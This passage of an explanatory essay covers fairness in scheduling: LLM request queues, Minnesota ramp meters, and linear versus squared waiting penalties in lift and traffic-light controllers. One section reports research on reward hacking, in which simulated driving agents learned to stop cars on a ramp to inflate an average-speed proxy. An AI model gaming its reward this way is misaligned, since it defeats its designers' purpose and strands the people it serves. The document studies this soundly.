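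Heavy-tailed job sizes are common in computing. Harchol-Balter and Scully cite a study of Google's Borg scheduler in which the largest 1% of jobs made up 99% of the work. At a road junction, though, all cars take about the same time to cross. The side-road car in the earlier example loses out because of the 20-second stop on the main road, so neither Bansal and Harchol-Balter's analysis nor the web-server test applies to it.

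### Requests to language models

The same choice arises on servers that run language models, since some replies are a few words long and others run to several pages. In *Clairvoyant*, Sundaresan (2026) measured both on an Apple M1 computer that handles one request at a time. Short replies took two seconds on average and long ones took 30. Under first-come-first-served, someone who wants a short reply may have to wait for a long one to finish. Interrupting the long reply would not help, because the server would have to discard the reply's stored working data and start it again.

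The length of a reply is unknown until the model has written it. Sundaresan's program, Clairvoyant, predicts it from 19 features of the request, such as the request's length, its main verb, and words like "brief" or "detailed". It then sends the requests that will probably get short replies first. On a consumer graphics card with a full queue, this reduced the median time from request to reply by 70% to 76% for requests with short replies. With requests arriving at random and the server busy 74% of the time, the reduction was 17%.

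These medians cover only the requests that the new order favours, so they do not show how much the overall average improved. Sundaresan warns that long requests may wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving, and adds a time limit to prevent this. On the M1, any request that has waited more than about six seconds moves to the front of the queue. He reports that with this limit, the 95th percentile of long requests' latency (the value that only the slowest 5% exceed) rises by less than 20%.

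A request can still wait much longer than the six-second limit, which Sundaresan describes as a guaranteed upper bound on the delay. The request has to wait for the current reply to finish, which may take 30 seconds, and then for any older requests that have also passed the limit. In a long queue, most requests will have passed it, so the server goes back to serving them roughly in order of arrival.

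Other designers have added similar safeguards. *Ranking Before Serving* (2025) ranks requests by their predicted reply lengths and includes a mechanism to prevent long ones from being put off indefinitely. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts requests with short prompts first, without predicting the replies, but gives high priority to any request that has waited past a threshold.

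*VelServe* (2026), which also processes short prompts first, cites evidence that size-based schedulers fail long requests far more often than short ones. It gives each prompt a deadline proportional to the processing time it needs. A long prompt can meet a deadline of three times its processing time if shorter prompts use no more than about two thirds of the server's capacity. This agrees with the 1/(1 − ρ) formula, since a prompt that gets a third of the server's time takes three times as long.

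*Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested the UniBoost scheduler for starvation at about 99% load, with one long request for every nine short ones. The test counts long requests as starved if their latency rises systematically with arrival order. UniBoost passed because latency rose by only about 0.0003 seconds from one request to the next. Its latencies for long requests were also comparable to those of shortest-job-first and SRPT. But a server with any spare capacity eventually catches up, so latencies should level off even if long requests always go last. The test can therefore detect delays that keep growing, but not a stable gap in which long requests wait much longer than short ones.

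## Where has minimising total delay left a few people waiting?

The side-road driver who never gets a green light is hypothetical, but drivers around Minneapolis and St Paul faced a milder version of the problem in the 1990s, when they queued on entry ramps so that the motorway could keep moving. Simulations have since produced more extreme cases, including an automated car that stopped on a ramp so that others could drive faster. Most of these systems were not simply minimising total waiting time, so each case needs careful interpretation before it counts as evidence against that objective.

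### Minnesota's ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a motorway entry ramp that releases cars a few at a time, which keeps motorway traffic below the level that causes stop-and-go driving. According to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014), meters mainly move delay from the motorway to the ramp. Minnesota's transport department installed them slowly in the 1970s and 1980s and much faster in the 1990s, because they sped up traffic for far less money than new lanes. Rush-hour traffic kept growing, and by the late 1990s some commuters faced long delays at some ramps.

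Ma and Zhang (2008) report in *An Efficiency-Equity Solution to the Integrated Corridor Control Problem* that drivers who had endured these delays questioned the system, and that the state legislature ordered the department to switch it off for eight weeks. The evaluators collected data for five weeks with the meters on, from 11 September to 15 October 2000, and for another five weeks after the switch-off on 16 October. They also ran surveys and focus groups in both periods (Cambridge Systematics, *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation*). All the weeks with meters came before the weeks without, so other changes that autumn, such as in the weather or daylight, could have affected the comparison. Five weeks may also be too short for drivers to settle into new routes.

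To estimate the effect on the whole region, Cambridge Systematics took the changes on a few selected corridors, including those in motorway speed, accident rates and ramp delay per vehicle, and applied them to similar stretches of road elsewhere. MnDOT, the transport department, concluded in its summary that metering was a cost-effective use of public money. It called the analysis conservative, partly because the costs included the region's entire congestion-management system. The analysis also valued an hour of unexpected delay the same as an hour of routine travel, although earlier research suggested that unexpected delay could be worth three times as much.

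A benefit-cost total adds up gains and losses across drivers, so it can be positive even if some are worse off. In *Ramp Meters on Trial*, Levinson and Zhang compared several motorways during the afternoon peak, with and without metering, on seven measures that included equity and the variation in travel times. Metering was particularly helpful for long trips relative to short ones. This makes sense, because a driver waits at the ramp once but saves time on every kilometre after that. If metering saved 20 seconds per kilometre and added a four-minute wait at the ramp, for example, only trips longer than 12 kilometres would be faster overall. The same people then lose time every day, because they live a short drive from work and enter at a busy ramp.

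Minnesota later capped each driver's ramp delay at four minutes. *Optimal Freeway Ramp Control without Origin-Destination Information* (Zhang and Levinson, 2003) describes the new version of the state's metering algorithm, called Stratified Zonal, that applies this limit. With a cap like this, the controller still counts every minute of waiting up to the limit equally.

Other cities had rules with a similar effect, though not always to make waits fairer. Many limited the length of ramp queues, originally to keep them from spilling onto local streets. In Denver, when one ramp was already releasing cars at its slowest permitted rate, the next ramp upstream had to hold back more cars.

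### Why the most efficient plan holds back one ramp

Zhang and Levinson's paper also explains why a controller that minimises total travel time would concentrate the waiting. They treat the motorway and its ramps as one system and assume that the meters do not affect when drivers arrive. Let Qₜ be the number of cars that leave the system in interval t, and T the end of the rush hour. The controller then maximises

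Σₜ (T − t)Qₜ.

A car that leaves at time t avoids spending the remaining T − t intervals in the system, so maximising the sum of these avoided intervals over all cars minimises total travel time, including time in ramp queues. The flow on each stretch of motorway must stay below that stretch's capacity, and a ramp meter cannot release more cars than are waiting. This is a linear programme, which means that the objective and constraints contain only sums with fixed weights, and no term depends on how long a particular driver has waited.

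Zhang and Levinson's numerical example has two ramps. The motorway carries 4,000 cars an hour (the unit is added here), and another 1,000 want to join at the upper ramp. A tenth of the traffic then leaves at an exit. Another 1,000 cars want to join at the lower ramp, and a fifth of the traffic leaves at a second exit. Beyond the second exit, the road can carry only 4,000 cars an hour, but 4,400 would arrive if both ramps were open. The first row of the table below is their solution, and the other two rows follow from the same figures.

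| Plan | Upper ramp admits | Lower ramp admits | Cars held back | Cars leaving the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the lower ramp | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hold back both equally | 737 | 737 | 526 | 5,474 |
| Hold back the upper ramp | 444 | 1,000 | 556 | 5,444 |

Holding a car at the upper ramp does less to relieve the bottleneck, because one car in ten would have left at the first exit anyway. The controller therefore makes cars wait only at the lower ramp, which is nearer the bottleneck. After half an hour, 250 cars are queueing there and none at the upper ramp. If the queue were split evenly, there would be about 132 cars at each ramp, or 263 in total. This would cut the longest queue almost in half and increase the number of waiting cars by only 5%, but a linear sum includes only the increase.

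If nobody used the first exit, all three plans would hold back the same number of cars, so the controller could pick any of them. If just one driver in ten takes that exit, the controller will always pick the plan that makes only one ramp's drivers wait.

Zhang and Levinson show that this rule is optimal for the two-ramp layout and argue that the same reasoning extends to longer motorways. They also expect it to be the least equitable rule, because it holds back traffic at the fewest ramps for the benefit of everyone on the motorway. In *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters*, a report for the transport department, Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh (2004) likewise state that the most efficient algorithm is the least equitable.

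To check that the rule could run in real time, Zhang and Levinson simulated a 20-kilometre stretch of a Minnesota highway with 24 entry ramps, using traffic data from an afternoon in March 2000. They compared it with the state's existing Zonal algorithm and with no metering at all. The results are totals in vehicle-hours, where one vehicle-hour is one car spending one hour:

| Control | Total travel time | Total ramp delay |
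|---|---|---|
| No metering | 6,929 | 0 |
| Minnesota's Zonal algorithm | 6,412 | 661 |
| Most efficient rule | 6,240 | 401 |

The most efficient rule reduced total travel time by 10%, compared with about 7% for the Zonal algorithm. It also caused 39% less total ramp delay, but the objection to it is that fewer ramps bear that delay. The table does not list waits for individual ramps or drivers, so the simulation does not show how much longer the worst-off drivers waited.

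Zhang and Levinson give two reasons for the difference of 172 vehicle-hours between the two algorithms, and only one concerns fairness. The Zonal algorithm spreads the metering over more ramps, which they regard as a concession to equity. It also monitors only a few places where congestion has formed in the past, whereas the efficient rule treats every stretch as a possible bottleneck.

Other researchers have found less conflict between the two goals. Ma and Zhang cite a simulation in which one metering algorithm was more equitable than another and about as efficient. In their own numerical experiments with ramp meters and city traffic signals together, efficiency was largely independent of their measures of equity. These findings are compatible with the linear programme, because a controller that falls short of the lowest possible total may be able to improve both efficiency and equity.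 Once it reaches that minimum, it can only become fairer by increasing the total, unless another plan has the same total.

### Giving long ramp waits more weight

Zhang and Levinson (2005), in *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters*, respond by changing the controller's objective to minimising weighted travel time. Under certain assumptions, this is equivalent to minimising ramp delay with a nonlinear weight. The equivalence is easiest to see when the meters keep the motorway flowing freely, because each driver's time on the motorway is then fixed and the controller can change only the ramp delay.

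To change who waits, a penalty has to be nonlinear. The weight has to rise with the length of the wait, so that the tenth minute on a ramp counts for more than the first. Zhang and Levinson's earlier paper notes that, in surveys and driving simulators, drivers value time on a ramp differently from time on a free-flowing road. If a minute on the ramp is twice as unpleasant as a minute of driving, doubling the weight on every ramp minute would reflect this. It might also lead the controller to meter less overall, but it would not make the controller share the waiting between the two ramps in the example. The 250 waiting cars would count as 500 and the 263 as 526, so holding back the lower ramp alone would still have the lower total.

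Zhang and Levinson used this objective to develop BEEX, a family of metering strategies that give equity different amounts of weight. They did so partly for political reasons, because the public may dislike an efficient strategy if its effects are unfair. They demonstrated BEEX in a traffic simulator, and the 2004 report called for field experiments with such strategies. The weights are difficult to choose in practice. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), which presents a newer ramp-metering strategy, lists sensitivity to the weights as the limitation of the 2005 method.

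### A car that stops so that others can go faster

Learning agents have produced a more extreme result on a simulated ramp. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In one of their tests, cars from an entry ramp had to merge onto a busy motorway. A neural network controlled the acceleration of a few automated cars, and the rest followed a standard model of human driving. The network observed the position and speed of each automated car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

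The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but their reward used average speed as a proxy for commute time because speed is easier to measure. They trained networks of different sizes with this reward. The smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the motorway traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars instead of merging. This raised average speed, because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down. It also raised average commute time, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

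The proxy can favour this. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more merge would slow all 21 to 27 metres per second. If the merging car stops instead, the average speed is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6 metres per second, which is higher than 27. As with a queue-length penalty, how long a car has already been stopped makes no difference, because its speed can't fall below zero.

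However, the experiment does not test the linear sum, because the proxy averages speed instead of adding up waits. For a fixed group of cars over a fixed period, a higher average speed does mean less total delay, because a car moving at half its normal speed loses half a second every second, and a stopped car loses the whole second. But on a real motorway, cars finish their trips and others take their place. Average speed covers only the cars on the road at each moment, so it can stay high while a few trips never end.

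A linear measure would have revealed the problem in this case. Average commute time, which is the sum of individual times divided by the number of people, rose when the cars stopped, so an agent rewarded for reducing it would have had a reason to merge. The experiment shows that an objective that does not depend on how long a car has been standing can lead an agent to leave it there, but it does not show that minimising total delay would have had the same effect.

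The result is also less uniform than the example suggests. For a related benchmark, Pan and colleagues labelled seven of 23 policies from this setting problematic, using only policies whose performance they could classify clearly. The benchmark runs lasted 270 steps, which is too short to tell whether a waiting car would eventually merge or wait forever. Across the paper's four environments, five of the nine proxies worsened results on the true objective, and in four of these the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. Testing a small network would therefore give little warning of what a larger one might do to the cars on the ramp.

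Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reuse the environment in *Correlated Proxies*. They define the true reward as the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles, which is a linear sum, and again use average speed as the proxy. When the automated cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed seems a sensible proxy. Once the cars are trained on it, the correlation no longer holds, and total commute time is longer than under the human-like policy.

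Their remedy penalises the agent for reaching situations that the human-like policy would rarely reach, and it prevented the failure in the traffic environment. The reward still counts everyone's time in the same way, but a car parked on a ramp is unusual in normal driving, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. The remedy would offer less protection if the original policy already kept some people waiting for a long time, because long waits would then be normal.

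### Starved approaches in mixed traffic

Most studies of traffic control report averages. Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, also measured the longest waits. They simulated 18 junctions from Colorado Springs with both human-driven and automated cars. The learned controllers use no traffic lights. Each automated car near a junction decides whether to stop or go, and the human drivers behind it have to do the same.

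The reward has three main parts. The first encourages a car to go when its own queue has been waiting. The second penalises variance in queue length across the junction's eight approaches. Islam and Li added it because a car rewarded only for serving its own queue might keep a minor road waiting indefinitely. The third penalises entering the junction when other cars are about to cross. Islam and Li compared this controller with ordinary traffic signals and with an earlier learned controller by Wang and colleagues that has no explicit fairness term. They ran each configuration ten times, with automated cars making up 40% to 90% of traffic.

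Islam and Li measured fairness by the 99th-percentile wait and by maximum starvation, the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on some approach stays above 60 seconds. The table gives results with 90% automated cars, except for the traffic signals, which they tested with human drivers only.

| Controller | Maximum starvation (seconds) | 99th-percentile wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 500.0 | 135.0 |
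| Wang and colleagues | 374.8 | 128.2 |
| Islam and Li | 139.5 | 60.6 |
| Islam and Li, with routing | 69.7 | 48.0 |

The last row adds a system that sends automated cars towards roads that have too few of them. The average wait was 7.09 seconds with traffic signals, 3.71 with the new controller and 3.34 with routing added. With traffic signals, then, one driver in a hundred waited at least 19 times as long as the average. (The average covers only time spent standing within 30 metres of a junction, so it leaves out some of the delay in long queues.)

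The 500 seconds for traffic signals is the highest possible value, because measurements lasted exactly 500 seconds, and the true figure could be larger. An approach where cars cross steadily after waiting 70 seconds each would also score 500, because its average wait would never drop below 60 seconds. The value therefore doesn't establish that some approaches were completely gridlocked, although Islam and Li take it as a sign of that.

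The new controller reduced both the average wait and the longest waits, so fairness did not increase overall delay here. As with the ramp-metering algorithms, this can happen when the earlier controllers had not already reached the lowest possible average. Routing did create a conflict between throughput and waiting times when only 40% of cars were automated. It raised the number of cars passing through each junction by 9%, but maximum starvation rose from 242.5 to 281 seconds, the 99th-percentile wait rose from 106.7 to 126.1 seconds, and the average wait rose slightly.

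Islam and Li did not test their controller without the fairness penalty, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty. Their controller also differs from the earlier one in its safety signals. They attribute part of the improvement in average waits to fewer conflicts between cars, which could shorten the longest waits too.

The fairness penalty, like any penalty based on queue length, also does not account for how long anyone has waited. If two approaches each have one car, and one driver has waited five seconds and the other five minutes, the variance between the two queues is zero, so the penalty would not help the second driver. The controller does observe average waiting times, though, and the first part of the reward uses them.

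### Which results depend on the sum?

Of these cases, only the linear programme isolates the sum of travel times as the cause. The traffic, exits and capacity are the same in every row of the two-ramp table, so the objective alone determines which ramp's drivers wait. This result comes from a model, and none of these studies tested it by changing the objective on a real road.

The Minnesota shut-off compared metering with no metering, so it did not test whether minimising total delay leaves a few people waiting. The drivers who complained were also reacting to the state's earlier algorithm, which spread the waiting over more ramps than strictly minimising total travel time would have. Their complaints show that drivers object to long ramp waits even when the system as a whole saves time.

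Neither simulation study with learning agents changed only how waiting was treated. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network and used average speed, while Islam and Li changed several parts of the controller together. A direct test would train the same agent on the same traffic twice, once with a linear penalty on waiting and once with a nonlinear one, and compare the full distributions of waits.

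## How does a convex penalty change who waits?

Researchers have tested nonlinear penalties on simulated lifts and on a simulated traffic light, changing the penalty for waiting and leaving the rest of the controller alone. In both cases, they replaced the sum of everyone's waits with a sum that includes the squares of the waits. The square is the simplest example of a convex penalty, a cost of waiting that rises by more with each extra minute than with the minute before. The first minute of a wait costs 1, the second adds 3 and the twentieth adds 39. (Mathematicians also count a straight line as convex, and they call a penalty like the square strictly convex.)

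### Why equal waits cost least

Let f(w) be the penalty for a wait of w minutes, so that the agent minimises the sum of f(w) over everyone. Suppose f is strictly convex and one person waits at least two minutes longer than another. Moving a minute from the longer wait to the shorter one lowers the sum, because the last minute of the long wait added more to the penalty than the extra minute adds to the short one. Such a penalty therefore satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which the linear sum fails. It is also impartial, since the same f applies to everyone.

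For the four drivers who wait 20 minutes between them, the sum of squares rises as the waiting becomes more concentrated:

| Waits (minutes) | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0, 5, 5, 10 | 20 | 150 |
| 0, 0, 5, 15 | 20 | 250 |
| 0, 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 400 |

The general result is Jensen's inequality. If n people wait m minutes on average, then

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ) ≥ n·f(m).

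The right-hand side is the penalty when everyone waits exactly m minutes, so for a fixed total, equal waits have the lowest penalty.

To see why, draw the straight line that touches the curve f at m, and call its slope s. A convex curve bends upwards, so it lies above this line everywhere except at m itself:

f(w) ≥ f(m) + s(w − m).

When we add this up over all n people, the last term vanishes because the differences from the average add up to zero, leaving n·f(m). For f(w) = w² with m = 5, the line is 25 + 10(w − 5). It gives −25 for each of the three drivers who don't wait and 175 for the one who waits 20 minutes, a total of 100. The squares of their waits add up to 400.

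### What the sum of squares measures

For the square, a short calculation shows exactly how much the inequality adds. Each wait equals the mean plus a deviation from it, so

wᵢ² = m² + 2m(wᵢ − m) + (wᵢ − m)².

The middle terms again cancel when added up, and the average of the last terms is the variance. The sum of squares is therefore

Σwᵢ² = n(m² + variance).

The waits (0, 0, 0, 20) have a mean of 5 and a variance of 75, so their squares sum to 4 × (25 + 75) = 400.

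When two plans have the same mean wait, their sums of squared waits differ only if their variances do. An agent penalised for squared waits therefore has a reason to choose first-come-first-served over last-come-first-served, which it lacked under the linear sum. The sum of squares also rises when everyone's wait grows by the same amount, although the variance stays the same. If all four people wait 20 minutes, the sum reaches 1,600.

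The formula combines the mean and the variance, so a low enough mean can make up for a lot of inequality. The waits (0, 0, 0, 9) have a sum of squares of 81, while (5, 5, 5, 5) have 100. An agent minimising squares would therefore choose the first set, even though one person does all the waiting and waits almost twice as long as anyone in the second.

Squaring the waits also limits how long one person has to wait for the sake of others, but the limit rises with the number of others. In an earlier example, an agent minimising the linear sum made one driver wait 16 minutes longer to save a thousand drivers one second each. Suppose all 1,001 drivers would otherwise have waited 30 seconds. Reducing a thousand waits to 29 seconds lowers the sum of squares by 59,000, while the extra 16 minutes raise it by 979,200, so an agent minimising squares would refuse. It would still make the one driver wait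 up to about 214 seconds longer. If a million drivers each saved a second, that limit would be more than two hours.

### Combining the sum and the squares

Raeis and Leon-Garcia use a penalty of w + αw² for each car, where the number α sets the weight on the squared part. At α = 0, this is the linear sum. Applied to the three plans from earlier, with waits in minutes, it gives the following totals:

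| Plan | Waits | Sum of waits | Sum of squares | Penalty at α = 0.005 | Penalty at α = 0.1 | Penalty at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 144 | 24.7 | 38.4 | 168 |
| Mixed | 4, 4, 4, 10 | 22 | 148 | 22.7 | 36.8 | 170 |
| Concentrated | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 400 | 22.0 | 60.0 | 420 |

The concentrated plan has the lowest penalty at α = 0.005, the mixed plan at α = 0.1 and the even plan at α = 1. The lowest-penalty plan changes where two plans tie. The concentrated and mixed plans tie when 20 + 400α = 22 + 148α, which gives α = 2/252, or about 0.008. The mixed and even plans tie when 22 + 148α = 24 + 144α, which gives α = 0.5.

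A very small weight on the squares rules out the 20-minute wait, but making the waits equal requires a weight about 60 times as large. Moving from the mixed plan to the even one shortens D's wait from 10 minutes to 6, which lowers the sum of squares by 64. It also lengthens three waits from 4 minutes to 6, which raises the sum by 60. The sum of squares therefore falls by only 4, and the weight must be large enough for that reduction to outweigh the two minutes added to the total wait.

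These values of α apply to waits measured in minutes. If waits are measured in seconds, the boundaries are 60 times smaller.

### Cubes and exponentials

Steeper penalties give more weight to the longest waits. Suppose four people could each wait six minutes, or one could wait ten minutes while the others go straight through. The second plan takes 10 minutes of waiting in total instead of 24.

| Penalty | Waits of 6, 6, 6, 6 | Waits of 0, 0, 0, 10 |
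|---|---|---|
| w² | 144 | 100 |
| w³ | 864 | 1,000 |
| 2ʷ, which doubles every minute | 256 | 1,027 |

An agent penalised by the square of each wait lets one person wait ten minutes. An agent penalised by the cube or the exponential makes everyone wait six minutes instead, which adds 14 minutes in total to shorten the longest wait by four minutes. Under the exponential, a ten-minute wait is penalised as much as 16 six-minute waits, but under the cube it is equivalent to fewer than five, and under the square to fewer than three.

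Brand and Nikovski (2004), in *Risk-Averse Group Elevator Scheduling*, point out that minimising the average wait implicitly assumes passengers are twice as dissatisfied when they wait twice as long. They find it more plausible that dissatisfaction grows faster than the wait, perhaps exponentially or as a power above 1. Their method can handle many such penalties, because a sum of powers of the wait can approximate any smooth function over a fixed range of waits.

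### A lift controller trained on squared waits

In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning* (1995), Crites and Barto chose to minimise the sum of lift passengers' squared waits because this tends to keep waits low while also encouraging fair service. The other objectives they considered included the average wait, the average of waiting and travel time together, and the percentage of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds. Their longer account, *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents* (1998), illustrates the choice with two passengers. Waits of 2 and 8 seconds have the same average as waits of 4 and 6 seconds, but the average of the squares is 34 for the first pair and 26 for the second.

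The simulation covers a building with ten floors and four lift cars during the afternoon rush, when most passengers are going down to the lobby. A separate learning agent controls each car, and its only real decision is whether to stop at the next floor or continue past it. All four agents receive the same penalty. The agents trained for 60,000 hours of simulated lift time, which took four days of computing.

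Crites and Barto compared the result with existing methods over 30 simulated hours. The table shows five of the controllers with downward traffic only. Their results do not include the variance, but it can be calculated from the other figures as the average squared wait minus the square of the average wait.

| Controller | Average wait (seconds) | Average squared wait | Implied variance | Waiting over 60 seconds |
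|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR | 21.4 | 674 | 216 | 1.12% |
| DLB | 19.4 | 658 | 282 | 2.74% |
| FIM | 16.0 | 359 | 103 | 0.11% |
| ESA | 15.1 | 338 | 110 | 0.25% |
| Learned, one network per car | 14.7 | 313 | 97 | 0.07% |

SECTOR gives each car a section of the building, much as many real lift systems do, while DLB is designed to balance the load between cars. DLB has the lower average wait and the lower average squared wait, yet more than twice as many of its passengers wait over a minute. The average squared wait is the squared mean plus the variance. DLB's mean is two seconds shorter, which lowers the squared mean by 82, more than offsetting its 66 higher variance.

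Another test added passengers going up from the lobby, at two a minute. FIM and the version of the learned controller that shares one network between the cars tied at an average squared wait of 476. FIM's average wait was longer, at 17.9 seconds compared with 16.9, but only 0.50% of its passengers waited over a minute, compared with 1.53%. The squared penalty therefore scores the two outcomes equally, even though one leaves three times as many people waiting more than a minute.

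The learned controller did best on every measure in the table, but this does not show that squaring the waits made its service fairer. Crites and Barto report no run in which the agents trained on linear waits. Compared with SECTOR, the average squared wait fell by 361, and about two thirds of this came from a shorter average wait rather than a smaller variance. A controller trained on the plain sum might have achieved much of the same improvement. The other controllers also show that the stated objective isn't decisive. FIM tries to minimise squared waits, but ESA, which tries to clear the waiting passengers as fast as possible, achieved a lower average square with downward traffic. (ESA also uses the number of people waiting on each floor, which a real lift would not know.)

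At each instant, the agents' penalty was the sum of the squares of the times that waiting passengers had waited so far. Without discounting, a wait of w seconds adds w³/3 to the total, so the penalty grows with the cube of the wait rather than its square. Discounting weakens this effect for long waits. At the rate Crites and Barto used, once a passenger has waited 200 seconds, each further second adds less to the penalty than the one before.

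### The same lift scheduler with and without squares

Brand and Nikovski's experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of squaring the wait. They compared two lift schedulers that were identical except that one minimises the expected wait and the other minimises the expected squared wait. Neither scheduler learns. When a passenger presses a button, the scheduler calculates how each possible assignment of lifts would affect the waits. The tests covered three buildings of 10 to 20 floors, four traffic patterns and three arrival rates, for 360 simulated hours per scheduler.

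| What the scheduler minimises | Average wait (seconds) | Average squared wait | Variance | Waiting over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 24.78 | 1,737 | 878 | 9.04% |
| Expected squared wait | 23.62 | 1,273 | 589 | 7.77% |

Squaring the waits reduced the variance by a third and the share of passengers waiting over a minute by about a seventh. (These variances are averages of the variance within each hour. They leave out the differences between quiet and busy hours, which is why they are smaller than the average squared wait minus the square of the average.)

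The average wait also fell by about a second, although only the first scheduler was designed to minimise it. Like the ramp-metering algorithms, the first scheduler must have fallen short of the lowest possible average. This is probably because both schedulers plan only for passengers who are already waiting, and an assignment that minimises their total wait may leave the lifts badly placed for the next arrivals.

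The scheduler has to square each possible wait before averaging, not after. Suppose one lift is certain to arrive in 30 seconds, while another is equally likely to arrive in 10 or 50 seconds, depending on where its passengers want to get off. Both have an expected wait of 30 seconds, whose square is 900. But the expected squared wait is 900 for the first lift and (100 + 2,500)/2 = 1,300 for the second. A scheduler that squares the expected wait treats the two lifts as equal and may choose the second.

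Brand and Nikovski say that many lift algorithms make this mistake because calculating one expected wait is much easier than considering every route a lift might take. Such an algorithm can reduce its penalty and still leave a few passengers with very long waits.

### A traffic light with and without squares

Raeis and Leon-Garcia do the same for a learning agent, training their traffic-light controller once with α = 0, which minimises the sum of waits, and once with α = 2. The agent receives the penalty in increments that grow with each car's age. Since every wait is a whole number of time steps, the squared part at α = 2 is always at least twice the linear part, so the comparison is roughly between the sum of waits and the sum of their squares.

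The experiment used SUMO, a traffic simulator, to model a junction between a major road with three lanes in each direction and a minor road with two. Cars on the major road arrive at random, at a steady average of one every five seconds from each side. Cars on the minor road come in short bursts with long gaps in between. An agent minimising total waiting has some reason to keep a small group of cars waiting on the minor road, because changing the lights stops the busier road for at least ten seconds.

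Raeis and Leon-Garcia trained their agents for 400 episodes and recorded the longest wait and the 95th-percentile wait in each. Both were much lower with α = 2. In a later test against two established methods, max-pressure and SOTL, the agent with α = 2 had the lowest maximum wait on the major road. On the minor road, it and max-pressure did best. SOTL let more cars on the major road through without any wait, but it had a longer tail of extreme waits on both roads.

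This is good evidence that squaring waits can shorten the longest ones, since the two agents see the same information and choose between the same actions. But it comes from one simulated junction and two values of α. The results are mostly in plots, and the comparison between the two agents does not include the average wait, so it doesn't show how much longer the other drivers waited, if at all.

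Raeis and Leon-Garcia explain the effect of α with Jain's fairness index, a measure from communication networks:

J = (Σwᵢ)² / (nΣwᵢ²).

The index is 1 when everyone waits equally long and 1/n when one person does all the waiting. It is 1 for the even plan, 0.82 for the mixed plan and 0.25 for the concentrated plan. For a fixed total wait, a lower sum of squares means a higher index. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn against maximising the index itself, because a junction could achieve a high index by making everyone wait equally long at the expense of traffic flow. Four waits of 20 minutes and four waits of five minutes both have an index of 1. The penalty w + αw² avoids this problem because it rises whenever anyone waits longer.

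Squaring waits also requires more information than adding them up, because the calculation uses each person's waiting time. A lift system records when someone pressed the button but not when others joined them, so Crites and Barto estimated the later arrivals from how often people had pressed it. Training with these estimates produced an average squared wait of 342, compared with 332 when the simulator supplied the true waits. *Deep Reinforcement Q-Learning for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control with Partial Detection* (2021) presents a traffic-light agent that can detect only some of the cars. Its penalty is the total squared delay of all cars, again to encourage fairness, so all its training has to take place in a simulator, where the delays of the undetected cars are available.

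### Squaring the queue instead of the waits

Some traffic controllers square the queue length, which is easier to measure than each car's wait. Although queue lengths summed over time give the total wait, their squares do not give the sum of squared waits. Squaring each lane's queue penalizes uneven queues. Two lanes of five cars give a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50, while an empty lane and a lane of ten give 100. But the penalty still doesn't depend on how long any car has waited. Ten cars that arrived in one lane a second ago add 100 per step, while a lone car that has waited for an hour adds 1.

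Squaring queue lengths can make someone in a short queue wait longer. Letting one car out of a lane of ten lowers the squared queue length by 100 − 81 = 19, while letting out a car that is alone in its lane lowers it by only 1. Either would lower the ordinary queue-length penalty by 1. In the earlier example of a car on a side road, the agent with the ordinary penalty served the car at a discount factor of 0.995. With squared queues, stopping the main road adds a penalty of 1² + 2² + … + 20² = 2,870, or more than 2,500 after discounting. The penalty for leaving the car there is still at most 200, so the agent never serves it.

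*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* includes a different version that adds up all the queues at a junction and then squares the total. This penalizes a long total queue especially heavily, regardless of which lane the cars are in. The average wait was 6.35 seconds in light traffic and 16.22 seconds in heavy traffic, compared with 6.59 and 16.21 seconds under the plain queue-length penalty. These differences are small compared with the variation between simulation runs. The results cover only average waits, so they do not show whether a few drivers waited much longer.

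Wireless engineers call a similar difficulty the last packet problem. Many wireless networks have to choose which links may transmit packets, which are small pieces of data, at a given moment. Giving priority to links with longer queues can keep every queue from growing without limit at any load the network can carry, and one standard proof of this uses a quadratic function of the queue lengths. But Ji, Joo and Shroff (2010), in *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks*, explain that the final packet of a transmission may wait a very long time, because no more packets arrive behind it and its queue stays short.

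Their solution sets each link's priority by how much longer the packet at the front of its queue has been in the network than the packet at the front of the previous queue on the route. This priority keeps rising until the link transmits. Ji and colleagues prove that the network can still carry the same loads, and in their simulations the excessive delays disappeared.

Max-pressure, the method that did well on the minor road in Raeis and Leon-Garcia's test, applies the same idea to traffic lights. It gives a green light to the directions with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. According to *A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* (2022), cars in a direction with little traffic can wait arbitrarily long under this rule. This is consistent with the good result on the minor road, because the cars there arrived in bursts and each burst creates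 a queue, which a single car at night would not. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) shows that many later versions still use queue length.

*A Novel Max Pressure Algorithm Based on Traffic Delay* replaces queue length with the total delay in the latest control interval. This may not help a lone driver, because a stopped car adds the same delay in every interval, no matter how long it has already waited.

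### Penalising waits over 60 seconds

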